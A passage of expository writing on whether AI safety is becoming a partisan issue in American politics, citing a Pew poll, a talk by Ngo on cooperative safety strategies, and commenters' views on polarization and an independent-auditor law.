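Trump gave the race to win as his reason for refusing to slow down, and someone who fully trusted the honesty of every signatory could have given the same reason. We can't tell from this whether the letter made people trust researchers more or less, because the attack on Hugging Face had made the dangers more visible in the same month.

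Opinion polls give a better idea of whether AI had become a party issue by 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but Republicans were more likely to trust the United States to regulate it effectively. The survey came before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the events of summer 2026, so the parties may have moved further apart since.

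The poll fits only part of Ngo's account of the two camps. A reader of his talk pointed out that many people on the left also fear concentrated power, and have long complained about how much a few technology companies control. A law that let independent auditors inspect AI companies, and let courts overrule the auditors, might therefore appeal to both sides.

A later comment on *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* was much more pessimistic. The commenter thought that Ngo and many of his readers had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep AI safety from dividing the parties once it becomes prominent. American politics, in the commenter's view, polarizes almost any issue that gets enough attention, and only electoral reform could change that. But legislators rarely pass difficult laws on subjects that get little public attention. If the commenter is right, researchers who want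 a law can't avoid the problem by being polite or leaving the campaigning to others. They would have to decide how much public attention the law needs, and accept that each party may then become less willing to believe findings that help the other.
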